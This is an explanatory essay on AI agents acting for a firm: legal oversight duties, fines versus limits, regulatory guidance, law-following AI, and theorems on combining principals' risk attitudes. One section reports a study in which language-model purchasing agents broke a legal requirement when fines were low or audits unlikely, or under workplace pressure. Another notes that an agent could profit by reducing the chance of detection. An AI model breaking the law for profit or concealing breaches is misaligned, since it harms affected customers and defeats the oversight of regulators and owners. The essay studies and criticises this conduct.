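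Directors also have to try to find out whether the company is obeying the law, a duty named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision. According to National Law Review, this means setting up an effective system of reporting and controls and responding to "red flags" that suggest misconduct.

In *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the first part to Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Shareholders alleged that the company's board had no food safety committee and no process of its own for discussing food safety, and the court let the case proceed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's "bottom-line requirement" that a board try in good faith to put a reasonable monitoring system in place. Reliable and lawful processing is as central to a payments firm as safe food is to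 Blue Bell, so the payments firm's directors would be taking a legal risk if they let an agent release software without arranging to hear about breaches of the 5% limit.

Officers have a similar duty. They run the business from day to day, so they are often the people who must pass warnings to the board. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed against David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources, over sexual harassment at the company. About five weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the company's directors, according to Goodwin (2023).

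An AI agent could make this duty easier to meet and harder to evade, because its logs can record every estimate, release and refusal. If the logs showed forty releases above the limit and the chief executive ignored them, shareholders would have a written record of the red flags. But the duty is still one of good faith, so directors who monitored the agent sensibly and missed a flaw in its estimates would probably not be liable. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance quotes the principle that Delaware law "does not demand omniscience".

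### The economists' case for a price

In Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, people obey a rule when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking it. This can produce good results if the fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the earlier example, tonight's release does the retailers $1m of harm on average, so if the regulator detects one breach in five, the right fine is $5m. The firm then pays $1m on average, so it has a reason to release only when its gain is larger than the harm.

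At that fine, tonight's release is worth nothing on average and the firm waits. But if a successful release would earn $5m instead of $2m, releasing would be worth $2.7m even after the fine. The firm could fully compensate the retailers and still profit, but a fixed 5% limit prohibits the release. In a 1982 article, Easterbrook and Fischel argued that managers may, and should, break some economic regulations when doing so is profitable, because the penalty measures how much the legislature wants firms to sacrifice to obey. They did not extend the argument to acts that are wrong in themselves, such as violence.

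Real fines seldom meet the model's conditions. A legislature may cap them, and a firm close to insolvency cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. The money usually goes to the state, so the retailers may receive nothing. Under this calculation, the firm also gains from concealment. At a fine of $5m, an agent that cut the chance of detection from 20% to 10% would save the firm $0.5m per release on average, without making any outage less likely.

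Robert Cooter's 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions* distinguishes a price, which someone pays to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which punishes something the law forbids. Cooter thought prices suit cases where officials can measure the harm, and sanctions suit cases where they can more easily identify the right behavior. The EU's emissions trading system uses both. A power company that buys allowances may lawfully emit the matching amount of carbon dioxide. A company without enough allowances pays a penalty for each excess tonne and must still surrender the missing allowances. An AI agent can therefore treat buying allowances as an ordinary cost, but it should not treat paying the penalty as a lawful alternative to buying them.

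A fine can also weaken a rule by seeming like a price for breaking it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres began fining them for it.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) looked for the same effect in twelve language models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt only stated the requirement, ten of the models complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. When the prompt described a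 likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%.

The researchers ran each condition only 25 times per model, so the smaller changes could be chance. They also introduced the fine and the low chance of an audit together, so the test cannot show which one mattered. Still, some agents clearly calculated whether complying with a legal requirement was worthwhile, though nobody had asked them to. For models that behave this way, Okamoto and Erol's team recommends leaving the size of the fine out of the agent's instructions.

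### Unclear rules and conflicting regulators

Many rules set no numerical limit. If the payments firm's regulator required only "adequate testing" before a release, the firm's lawyers might think there was a 70% chance that a court would find tonight's testing adequate. The founder and the fund could then disagree about legal risk without either proposing to knowingly break a rule. The firm may reasonably weigh the 30% chance of an adverse ruling, and the fines and lawsuits that could follow, much as it weighs other uncertain losses.

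The agent has to separate the chance that an act is illegal from the chance that anyone will catch it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, and point out that the prediction must leave out bribed judges, hidden evidence and presidential pardons, since these can affect the outcome of a case without changing whether the conduct was legal. The agent should therefore ask how an honest court with all the facts would decide, even if the release would probably never come to court.

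Predicting how a judge would rule and relying on the agent's own reading of the law both have problems. Some legal questions are unlikely ever to reach a judge, which leaves the agent little to predict. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach radical conclusions and act on them. A firm can reduce both problems by having its lawyers choose and record an interpretation for the agent to apply each time. A legally risky decision is also harder to defend when an agent makes it every day than when a manager makes it once a year. A firm that takes a hundred unrelated legal positions, each with a 30% chance of being unlawful, should expect to break the law about thirty times.

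An agent has to handle disagreement between regulators differently from disagreement between shareholders. If one country's regulator allows a 5% chance of an outage and another's allows 2%, an agent that averaged the limits would use 3.5% and break the second country's rule. A single release that serves both countries has to meet the 2% limit. If the firm can release separately in each country, the agent can apply each country's own limit.

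Sometimes no option is lawful. One authority might require firms to close a known security hole within a day, while another forbids any release before full testing. Limits on probability can conflict in the same way. In the earlier example, waiting left a 6% chance of a breach and releasing carried a 10% chance of an outage, so a 5% limit on each risk would rule out both options. An optimiser that finds no permitted action may stop or return an error, which in practice means waiting. The firm should specify a fallback, such as alerting a person and asking the regulators for a waiver, while choosing the option that harms customers least in the meantime.

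### Laws that define acceptable risk

Some laws leave the firm to judge what risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible through design, and then to judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they have set in advance. The Act gives no general figure for those thresholds.

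These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the category that includes AI systems for hiring and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. An agent that only releases payment software would probably fall outside both groups, but one that decides which customers get credit would be in the first. Even when the duties apply, Article 9 would not make the pension fund's $1bn the measure of acceptable risk, because the Act's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

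British workplace safety law gives a more definite test. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts take the meaning of that phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. As a formula, the employer may skip the precaution only if

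C > k × B

where C is the cost, B is the value of the harm avoided and k is greater than 1. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set k at 1. The Act does not fix a value for k.

Suppose an agent schedules maintenance at a warehouse, and a £10,000 inspection would remove a 1-in-400 chance of a death. If the firm values preventing a death at £2m, the inspection is worth £5,000 and fails a cost-benefit test. But under the gross-disproportion test, the firm would find it hard to justify skipping an inspection that costs only twice its benefit, so the agent should schedule it.

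The test thus weighs safety against cost but heavily favors the worker. Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines it with upper limits on risk. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, suggests that a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is generally intolerable whatever the benefits. Below those levels, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. An agent could do the same, using fixed limits to exclude the riskiest options and a comparison of cost and risk, weighted toward safety, to choose among the rest.

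### What supervisors ask of firms that use agents

Financial supervisors' rules on technology cover the payments firm's systems whether a person or an agent changes them. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority requires payment firms, among others, to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm to customers or the financial system became intolerable. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Each firm sets its own tolerances, but must base them on harm to others rather than on its own appetite for loss.

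An impact tolerance limits how long an outage lasts, not how likely one is. So instead of releasing the update to everyone or waiting, the agent could release it to a few customers and keep the old version ready to restore service within minutes if the update fails.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a financial firm's management body to set its tolerance for technology risk. It also requires firms to test, assess and approve changes to their systems before making them. An EU payments firm that released tonight's update before full testing could therefore break the law even if the chance of an outage were only 1%. More detailed rules allow emergency changes, which a bank might need to close a security hole quickly, but the firm must document and review them afterward.

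Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has written guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) tells firms to consider how severe an error would be, whether they could reverse it and how much freedom the agent has. Firms should require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and track how often and how quickly reviewers override the agent to check that this approval is meaningful. Users with different appetites for risk may also add their own limits to the organisation's, such as requiring their approval for every purchase above a certain sum.

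Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA sets no acceptable level of risk and leaves each firm to decide whether the risk that remains after its controls is tolerable. IMDA is firmer about how to enforce limits, and says firms should block an agent's access to a tool it should not use rather than tell it in a prompt to avoid the tool.

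One of IMDA's case studies resembles the payments firm's problem. Dayos, a software company, scored each kind of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes releasing software to live systems. Under that policy, the agent would not handle tonight's update, whatever the update's expected value. The policy is easy to enforce, but it prevents the agent from making releases that everyone at the firm would accept.

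### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building respect for the law into the agent itself. Their "law-following AI" would treat the law as a constraint. It would be loyal to its principals only within the law, and would refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which, like the "bad man" in an 1897 essay by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, obeys the law only when the expected punishment (the deduction qF) outweighs the gain.

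O'Keefe and colleagues give two main reasons for designing AI agents to follow the law. First, agency law already excuses human agents from obeying unlawful instructions, on the assumption that they have their own duty to follow the law and can be punished for breaking it. An AI agent does not fear punishment, so its designers have to supply that restraint. The second reason is legitimacy, since a firm's owners may reject a developer's moral views but are already subject to laws made through a democratic process. O'Keefe and colleagues make the case most strongly for AI agents used by governments, because officials often have immunity from lawsuits. They are unsure which requirements private firms should face before deployment, but suggest that firms could be required to disclose which laws an agent follows and how reliably.

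More than forty scholars debated law-following AI at Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records several objections. Some participants thought that liability and market pressure could restrain private firms well enough. Others doubted this, because insurers will pay many of the claims, and insurance has done little to improve companies' cybersecurity. Another objection was that an agent serving many people has a network of duties that a simple model of commands and legal limits does not capture.

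Participants also worried about perfect compliance. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively, and people resent automatic enforcement even of traffic laws they support. If every agent strictly obeyed every rule, rarely enforced provisions could suddenly become very burdensome. O'Keefe and colleagues partly agree, saying that agents should probably not have to follow literally every law and that some disobedience may be necessary for the law to develop. This is a reason for the payments firm to distinguish a regulator's explicit ceiling from an obsolete filing requirement, but it doesn't justify letting the agent exceed the ceiling when the profit is high.

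Current models do not reliably behave like law-following agents. In the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues also tested the agents under workplace pressure. With the regulation worded as a neutral statement, a board policy that put cost first reduced five models' compliance to between 0% and 4%. When an employee cited an urgent deadline and the prompt described weak enforcement, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one of the twelve models. Most of the models were open-weight systems rather than the strongest available in late 2026, but the result supports IMDA's advice to enforce limits outside the model where possible. For the payments firm, that means a release system that rejects any update whose independently estimated chance of an outage exceeds 5%.

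An agent that always obeyed the law could still contribute to harms the law did not anticipate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that existing laws were written for people and human organizations, and that actions that are harmless when people take them may become harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. A limit on each firm also does not prevent the shared-model failures that worry diversified investors. If a thousand firms each released an update with a 4% chance of an outage, all would be within the 5% limit, but a common flaw could make them all fail on the same night.

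## Whether differing risk attitudes can be combined consistently

Legal limits rule some actions out, but a firm still needs a way to choose among the rest. Its agent can combine everyone's risk attitudes using Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities if everyone follows expected utility theory and accepts the same probabilities. People often do neither, and several theorems show that some reasonable-looking requirements on a compromise then conflict. A few of these conflicts arise even when people meet both conditions.

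### Separating caution from the value of outcomes

Buchak's risk-weighted utility, which keeps caution separate from the value of outcomes, builds on the rank-dependent utility that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. The two-outcome formula behind the engineers' bonus is the simplest case of Buchak's theory. For any number of outcomes, ranked from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ,

value = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pₖ) × [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)], summed from k = 2 to n

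where Pₖ is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xₖ. The person starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, weighted by the risk function r.

For someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally, tonight's release is worth −8 + 0.81 × 10, or $0.1m, so they would wait. If the release had a 10% chance of losing $8m, a 60% chance of gaining $2m and a 30% chance of gaining $5m, it would be worth −8 + 0.81 × 10 + 0.09 × 3, or $0.37m, although its average payoff is $1.9m. The $8m loss counts as if it were 19% likely and the $5m gain as if it were 9% likely, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability.

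The main evidence that people weigh risks this way comes from a puzzle Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and Mogensen sets out the prizes as follows.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| B | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| C | $0 | $5m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1m | $1m |

People tend to prefer B to A, and C to D. No utility curve can produce both choices, because A and B pay the same on tickets 1–89, as do C and D, and on the other eleven tickets A is identical to C and B to D. Risk-weighted utility can produce both. If $0, $1m and $5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², then A is worth 0.990 and B is worth 1, while C is worth 0.020 and D is worth 0.012. An agent that used an exponential utility curve for a principal with these preferences would get one of the two choices wrong, whatever its risk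 tolerance setting.

Defenders of expected utility theory reply that the outcomes include more than money, such as the regret of drawing ticket 100 after turning down a certain $1m. But if people may reasonably differ in their risk functions, the question is whether a group can respect all of those functions.

### Blessenohl's dilemma

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued in 2020 that differing risk attitudes sometimes can't be combined consistently. Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, summarises the dilemma as a choice between acts that everyone likes less than some alternative and acts that are sure to turn out worse than some alternative.

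For example, suppose an agent must choose between two plans whose results depend on a fair coin toss. The plans affect a cautious person, with r(p) = p², and a bolder, risk-neutral one. The figures are in units of value, which measure how good each result is for the person who gets it.

| | Heads: cautious person | Heads: bold person | Tails: cautious person | Tails: bold person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
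| Plan X | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Plan Y | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Both people prefer Y. The cautious person values X at 0.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 3, which is less than the certain 4 they would get from Y. The bold person values Y at its average of 5, which is more than the certain 4.5 they would get from X.

If the coin lands heads, X gives one person 10.5 and the other 4.5, while Y gives one person 10 and the other 4. If it lands tails, X gives 4.5 and 0.5, while Y gives 4 and 0. If it does not matter who gets what, X is better either way.

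Three principles conflict here. The ex ante Pareto principle favors Y. Statewise dominance, the principle that the agent should prefer an option that turns out better in every possible case, favors X. X counts as better in every case only under anonymity, the principle that swapping who gets which result makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

The dilemma arises even when the two people differ only slightly. If the bold person gives an even chance a weight of 0.50 and the cautious one gives it 0.48, X still has an advantage, though a smaller one. If X gives the cautious person 10.05 or 0.05 and the bold one 4.95, while Y gives the cautious person 4.9 and the bold one 10 or 0, both people prefer Y.

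*Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* reaches a similar conflict without a swap. In its example, the first of two patients is risk neutral and the second has the risk function r(p) = p².

| | State 1 (50%) | State 2 (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 0 and 2.7 | 7 and 2.7 |
| Distribution B | 1.9 and 1.9 | 4.9 and 4.9 |

The first patient values A at 3.5 and B at 3.4, and the second values A at 2.7 and B at 2.65, so both prefer A. But in each state B gives a higher total and shares it equally, so a utilitarian and an egalitarian would both choose B.

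Giving everyone the same risk attitude does not always help. Mogensen's example divides the four Allais gambles between Afryea and Beom-seok, who share the same cautious attitude. Both prefer option F, although option E pays the same two prizes as F on every ticket. If E paid each of them one dollar more on every ticket, it would give a better outcome whichever ticket was drawn, but both would still prefer F.

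### Which principle to give up

One response is to deny that the table measures anything real. On this view, value is whatever quantity a rational person maximises on average, so nobody can be cautious about value itself and the dilemma can't arise. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, objects that this makes a person's risk attitude part of how well off they are. Someone concerned only with a stranger's welfare would hope the stranger was in less pain, but would not care whether the stranger was cautious or bold. Anyone who accepts Allais-style choices as rational also can't give this response, because those choices don't maximise the average of any quantity attached to the outcomes.

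In the 2022 article, Cibinel argues that the problem can be solved by considering people's complaints. On this kind of account, the agent looks for the plan it can justify to each person. If it picks Y and the coin lands heads, the cautious person gets 4 instead of the 10.5 that X would have given them, but they can hardly complain about a plan they preferred knowing the odds. If the agent picks X, both people can complain that it gave them a prospect they liked less, and that the extra half unit doesn't justify this to either of them. The agent should therefore choose Y.

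This reply has a drawback. Cibinel (2024) proves that if people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are about their own welfare, an agent that follows both unanimity and dominance must accept one of two conclusions. Either two outcomes can differ in goodness even though every person is equally well off in both, or people's risk attitudes affect how much their welfare counts even when there is no risk.

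Someone who takes the first option can say that an outcome is better if it results from a gamble that everyone wanted. That is sensible as a view about blame, but taken to an extreme it implies that a disaster for everyone is better than an outcome in which everyone does well, as long as the disaster came from the preferred gamble. The second option has odd results too. In one of Cibinel's examples, a group adds up utilities that reflect each person's risk attitude. It prefers to give a guaranteed benefit of 10 to a risk-neutral person rather than a risk-averse one, but a guaranteed benefit of 2 to the risk-averse person, even though each benefit is equally good for whoever gets it. A firm that used such a rule to share out bonuses would give the large ones to risk-neutral staff and not to cautious staff.

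The remaining option is to reject unanimity, as an agent does if it picks X because X has the higher average total. According to *Assessing risky social situations*, economists who reject unanimity usually argue that people judging their own prospects overlook the inequality a gamble will leave behind. That argument doesn't help here, because the gap between the two people is 6 on heads and 4 on tails under either plan. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that Blessenohl's conflict arises even where the standard arguments against unanimity do not apply.

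The complaints-based reply is more convincing when the people affected are few, well informed and able to say what they want. X looks better only to someone who doesn't mind which of the two gets the larger share, and both of them do mind. The case for X is stronger in a large population, where the agent can't ask people and one person's bad luck is likely to be another's good luck.

### A group that grows more cautious with its members

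The next result requires neither risk functions nor disagreement about probabilities. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, assumes that each person and the group follow expected utility theory, and that each person cares only about what they receive. He requires the group to prefer one prospect to another whenever every member does, and to become no less cautious when every member becomes more cautious.

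Only a kind of dictatorship satisfies both. As long as people's preferences among outcomes that involve no risk stay the same, the group's attitude to risk must match one particular member's. If only money is at stake, these preferences are fixed, since each person wants more for themselves. The same member would therefore dictate the group's attitude to risk, whatever the others' attitudes were.

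The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that a group that respects unanimity must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. When the agent uses that sum to compare ways of dividing a guaranteed amount of money, the result depends on how curved the utility functions are, and so on how cautious the members are. But under the usual definition, one attitude is more cautious than another only if both rank riskless outcomes in the same way. A group whose ranking of riskless outcomes changes with its members' caution can't meet this condition, and the ranking is sure to stay fixed only if one member has all the weight.

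A group can switch from a certain outcome to a risky one when all its members become more cautious. Suppose a firm can give one engineer $10,000 and the other nothing, or toss a coin that gives each of them either $4,000 or $5,000. If both engineers are risk neutral and have equal weight, the group prefers the certain $10,000 to the gamble, which has an average total of $9,000. If both become more cautious, so that the utility of a bonus is its square root, the certain plan scores 100 and the gamble about 134, so the group prefers the gamble. This happens because the engineers' caution also makes the group care more about equality, and the gamble divides the money more equally.

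Hayashi sees two ways to avoid the dictatorship. The group can let risk attitudes influence how it divides sums that involve no risk, or it can stop treating those attitudes as tastes for which each person is responsible, which would weaken the case for unanimity. He adds that the group's aversion to risk may be tied so closely to its aversion to inequality because the group itself is required to follow expected utility theory.

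### Comparing a cautious person with a bold one

A firm may also want its agent to find out who would be worst off, for example so that it can protect that person first. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that such comparisons run into trouble even before anyone adds people's interests together. They consider three principles:

- If one person's situation is at least as good as another's however events turn out, it is at least as good overall.
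- When comparing two prospects for the same person, the evaluator should follow that person's preferences.
- When there is no risk, people's attitudes to risk are irrelevant to how well off they are.

No ranking can satisfy all three principles. Two people can value guaranteed incomes identically but differ in caution, so that the first is indifferent between gambles A and B while the second prefers one of them. Once gamble A has paid out, the third principle implies that the two people would be equally well off with the same income. This is true whatever the outcome, so by the first principle they are also equally well off facing gamble A. The same reasoning applies to gamble B. But the first person is equally well off with either gamble, so the second must be too, which contradicts the second person's preference.

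Certainty equivalents, which businesses already use, avoid the contradiction by breaking the first principle. Suppose a cautious engineer will get $4,000 if a coin lands heads and $100,000 if it lands tails, while a risk-neutral colleague will get nothing on heads and $90,000 on tails. If the engineer's utility is the square root of income, the certainty equivalent of the engineer's gamble is $36,000, compared with $45,000 for the colleague's. An agent that used these figures would compensate the engineer, who will be richer than the colleague however the coin lands. Once it landed, the agent would reverse its judgment. Fleurbaey and Zuber warn that recalculating certainty equivalents at different dates can produce such inconsistencies.

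### When nobody knows the probabilities

The firm may have no reliable estimate of the chance that a new kind of update will cause an outage. Some people respond by considering a range of probabilities and judging each option by its worst average outcome across that range. A risk-neutral person who thought the chance of an outage was between 5% and 20% would use 20%. At that probability, tonight's release would be worth nothing on average, so this person would wait.

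*Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) examines whether a group can combine its members' attitudes toward unknown probabilities. The paper assumes that the group's preferences belong to the same broad family as its members', that everyone is neutral toward some basic set of options (such as those with known odds), and that people's tastes vary enough for some choices to matter to one person alone. If the group also respects unanimity, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' valuations, and any two members with positive weight must both be neutral about unknown probabilities. A member who dislikes unknown probabilities therefore either dictates the group's choices or has no influence, even if everyone considers the same range of probabilities.

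An example adapted from theirs shows how a group can reject a plan that all its members prefer. Ann and Bob each want the firm to fund their own project, which is worth 1 to them, and get nothing from the other's. The firm could let an audit decide which project to fund, but nobody has any idea how the audit will turn out. Or it could hold a lottery that gives each project a 10% chance of funding, with an 80% chance that neither is funded. Ann and Bob both judge the audit by its worst case, which is worth 0 to them, so both prefer the lottery. But the audit always leads to one project being funded, so a group that reasoned as they do and gave them equal weight would value the audit at 0.5 and the lottery at only 0.1. It would choose the audit even though both of them prefer the lottery.

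Risks that are large for each person cancel out for the group, as in Blessenohl's dilemma. An agent could respect Ann and Bob's choice by adding up their separate valuations, but it would then pick the lottery over a plan certain to do more good in total.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People can also agree on a plan because they disagree about the facts. For example, the payments firm could make a price change that will move customers between its card and transfers divisions. The head of whichever division gains customers will be $1m better off, and the other head will be $2m worse off. If each is 80% sure of gaining, each expects to be $0.4m better off (0.8 × $1m − 0.2 × $2m). Both therefore want the change, even though together they are certain to lose $1m.

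Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity and argued in 2016 that a group need not respect it. No single forecast would justify the change to both heads, because each would need at least a two-thirds chance of gaining. Cibinel likewise applies unanimity only where everyone has the same evidence and beliefs.

A group would want such an exception because of the theorems on differing beliefs. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s showed that if members' beliefs differ, a group that follows expected utility theory and respects every unanimous preference must let one member dictate. Nakamura (2025) recounts these results in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*

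It might seem that the group could escape by being less precise about its beliefs, or by leaving some options unranked. Nakamura tests this with a model in which people can find some forecasts more plausible than others. A person with utility function u accepts option f over option g only if

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every forecast p

where s ranges over the possible states of the world. The term c(p) is an allowance, which is zero for the forecasts the person finds most plausible and larger for the others. An implausible forecast can therefore block a choice only if it makes f look much worse than g.

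If people's tastes vary enough, a group that respects unanimity must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For each forecast, the group's allowance must also be at least as large as each member's allowance multiplied by that member's weight. If it were smaller for some member, one could construct a choice that mattered only to that member, which the member would accept and the group would refuse, violating unanimity.

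The group must still have at least one most plausible forecast, with an allowance of zero, so every member with any weight must also find that forecast most plausible. If the founder's single best estimate of the chance of an outage is 10% and the fund's is 9%, the group has to ignore either the founder or the fund, even though both take anything from 5% to 15% seriously. If each party instead considered all the forecasts in its range equally plausible, the ranges would only need to overlap.

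A less drastic remedy is to respect unanimity only where beliefs agree. Gajdos and colleagues describe a result by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which a group that follows this weaker requirement combines its members' probabilities into one forecast and their utilities into one sum. For the two division heads, the average forecast would be 50%, and the agent would reject the price change. But the remedy requires everyone to have precise probabilities, so it fails for people like Ann and Bob, who share the same range of probabilities and still can't combine their attitudes.

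### An agent that settles its principals' bets

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a shared agent that respects the beliefs of all its principals, even when they disagree about the facts. The principals must choose the agent's policy before it starts work. The policy should be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each judging by their own beliefs.

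In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the color. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot that kept the weights on their interests fixed after seeing the cake could not follow it.

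The general rule comes from splitting each principal's expected utility according to what the agent might observe. After observing o, a Pareto-optimal agent gives principal j a weight proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(o)

where wⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ(o) is the probability that the principal had assigned to that observation. The formula resembles the one for updating beliefs on evidence, but here it changes how much the agent cares about each principal.

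At the payments firm, suppose the founder thinks each update has a 20% chance of causing an outage and the fund thinks 5%, and they start with equal weights. After ten updates without an outage, the fund has about 85% of the weight. An outage on the eleventh would reduce that to 58%. The fund gains influence over everything the agent does, including how much risk it takes in matters unrelated to outages.

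This makes some sense for two companies in a joint venture, which can both judge what they are agreeing to. It is harder to defend for engineers or customers. An engineer who was wrong about outages still has as much to lose from the next one. The policy is also a case of spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob both agree to the bet, although it gives them a total of 30 and splitting the cake would give them 40 whatever its color.

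Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and no longer revise their own in response. This assumption does not hold for colleagues who have not yet compared their evidence, so an agent should help them do that before it lets them bet.

### Choices over the firm's money

Many of an agent's decisions affect only how much money the firm makes, which the owners share in fixed proportions. This rules out several of the conflicts.

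| Result | Does it affect total money shared in fixed proportions? |
|---|---|
| Blessenohl's dilemma | No. A higher total gives every owner more, so all of them prefer a plan that does better in every case. |
| Hayashi | No. The agent never compares ways of dividing a certain sum. |
| Fleurbaey and Zuber | No. The agent never has to decide which owner is worse off. |
| Gajdos and colleagues | Yes, if owners dislike unknown probabilities and their utility curves differ. |
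| Differing beliefs | Yes, if the owners' utility curves differ. |

If the owners are all risk neutral, differing beliefs are easy to handle. The agent can average their probabilities, weighted by shareholding, and it will never go against a preference they all share. If two equal owners put the chance of an outage at 10% and 20%, the agent would use 15%, value tonight's release at $0.5m and go ahead.

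The founder and the fund can't rely on this, because their curves differ. At $5m, the founder is indifferent between a gamble and its certainty equivalent, while the fund is not. At $1bn, the fund is indifferent and the founder is not. These choices provide the variety in tastes that the theorems require. The firm's best option is to adopt one estimate of the chance of an outage and only then combine attitudes to risk. This will sometimes override a unanimous preference, but only one that depends on people holding different forecasts. A founder who still expects more outages than the fund does can buy insurance from the fund, so the two settle their bet with money instead of control over the agent.

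When a plan divides money unevenly, a contract can remove Blessenohl's dilemma. If the units in the coin example are millions of dollars, the agent can choose X after the two people agree that the cautious one will pay the other $6m on heads and receive $4m on tails. The cautious person then gets a certain $4.5m, and the bold one gets $10.5m on heads or $0.5m on tails. Either way, each is $0.5m better off than under Y. For losses that money can't compensate for, the agent still has to choose between the option everyone prefers and the option that is certain to turn out better.

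## Whether to judge each decision alone or all of them together

A payments firm's agent may handle hundreds of releases a year. Someone who would turn down tonight's release might accept a hundred like it, because the gains and losses would largely average out. Two people with the same attitude to risk can therefore disagree about a release because one is judging it alone and the other is judging it together with the rest of the year's releases.

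### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) imagines an AI system that coordinates rescues. It can send its team to one accident and certainly save one person, or to another and have an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Choosing the second accident would save 1.5 lives on average. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would still choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

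Caution looks unreasonable to a designer who has to decide how AI agents will handle many cases. Over a hundred independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%.

Thoma calls the resulting difficulty the moral proxy problem. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system that cannot be responsible for its own choices stands in for some person, and should choose as that person reasonably could.
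2. An individual user, or the worker whom the system replaces, faces one such choice and can reasonably be cautious.
3. A designer or regulator settles many independent choices at once. Being risk neutral in each is almost certain to produce a better total, so this person cannot reasonably be very cautious.
4. The same system cannot do both, so somebody must first decide whom it stands in for.

Engineers usually build AI systems to maximise the expected value of some objective. According to Thoma, this tacitly adopts the designer's perspective.

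The third step depends on how good the gamble is and how often it recurs. In a variant of the rescue case, the chance of saving three people is only 34%. A hundred gambles would save 102 people on average, but would save fewer than 100 about 46% of the time. It would take about 20,000 gambles to reduce the chance of saving fewer than one person per gamble to 2%.

### One manager and the head office

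Thoma writes about users, designers and regulators, but the argument can extend to a firm. A manager in charge of one release is in the individual user's position, and a head office that sets policy for hundreds of releases is in the designer's.

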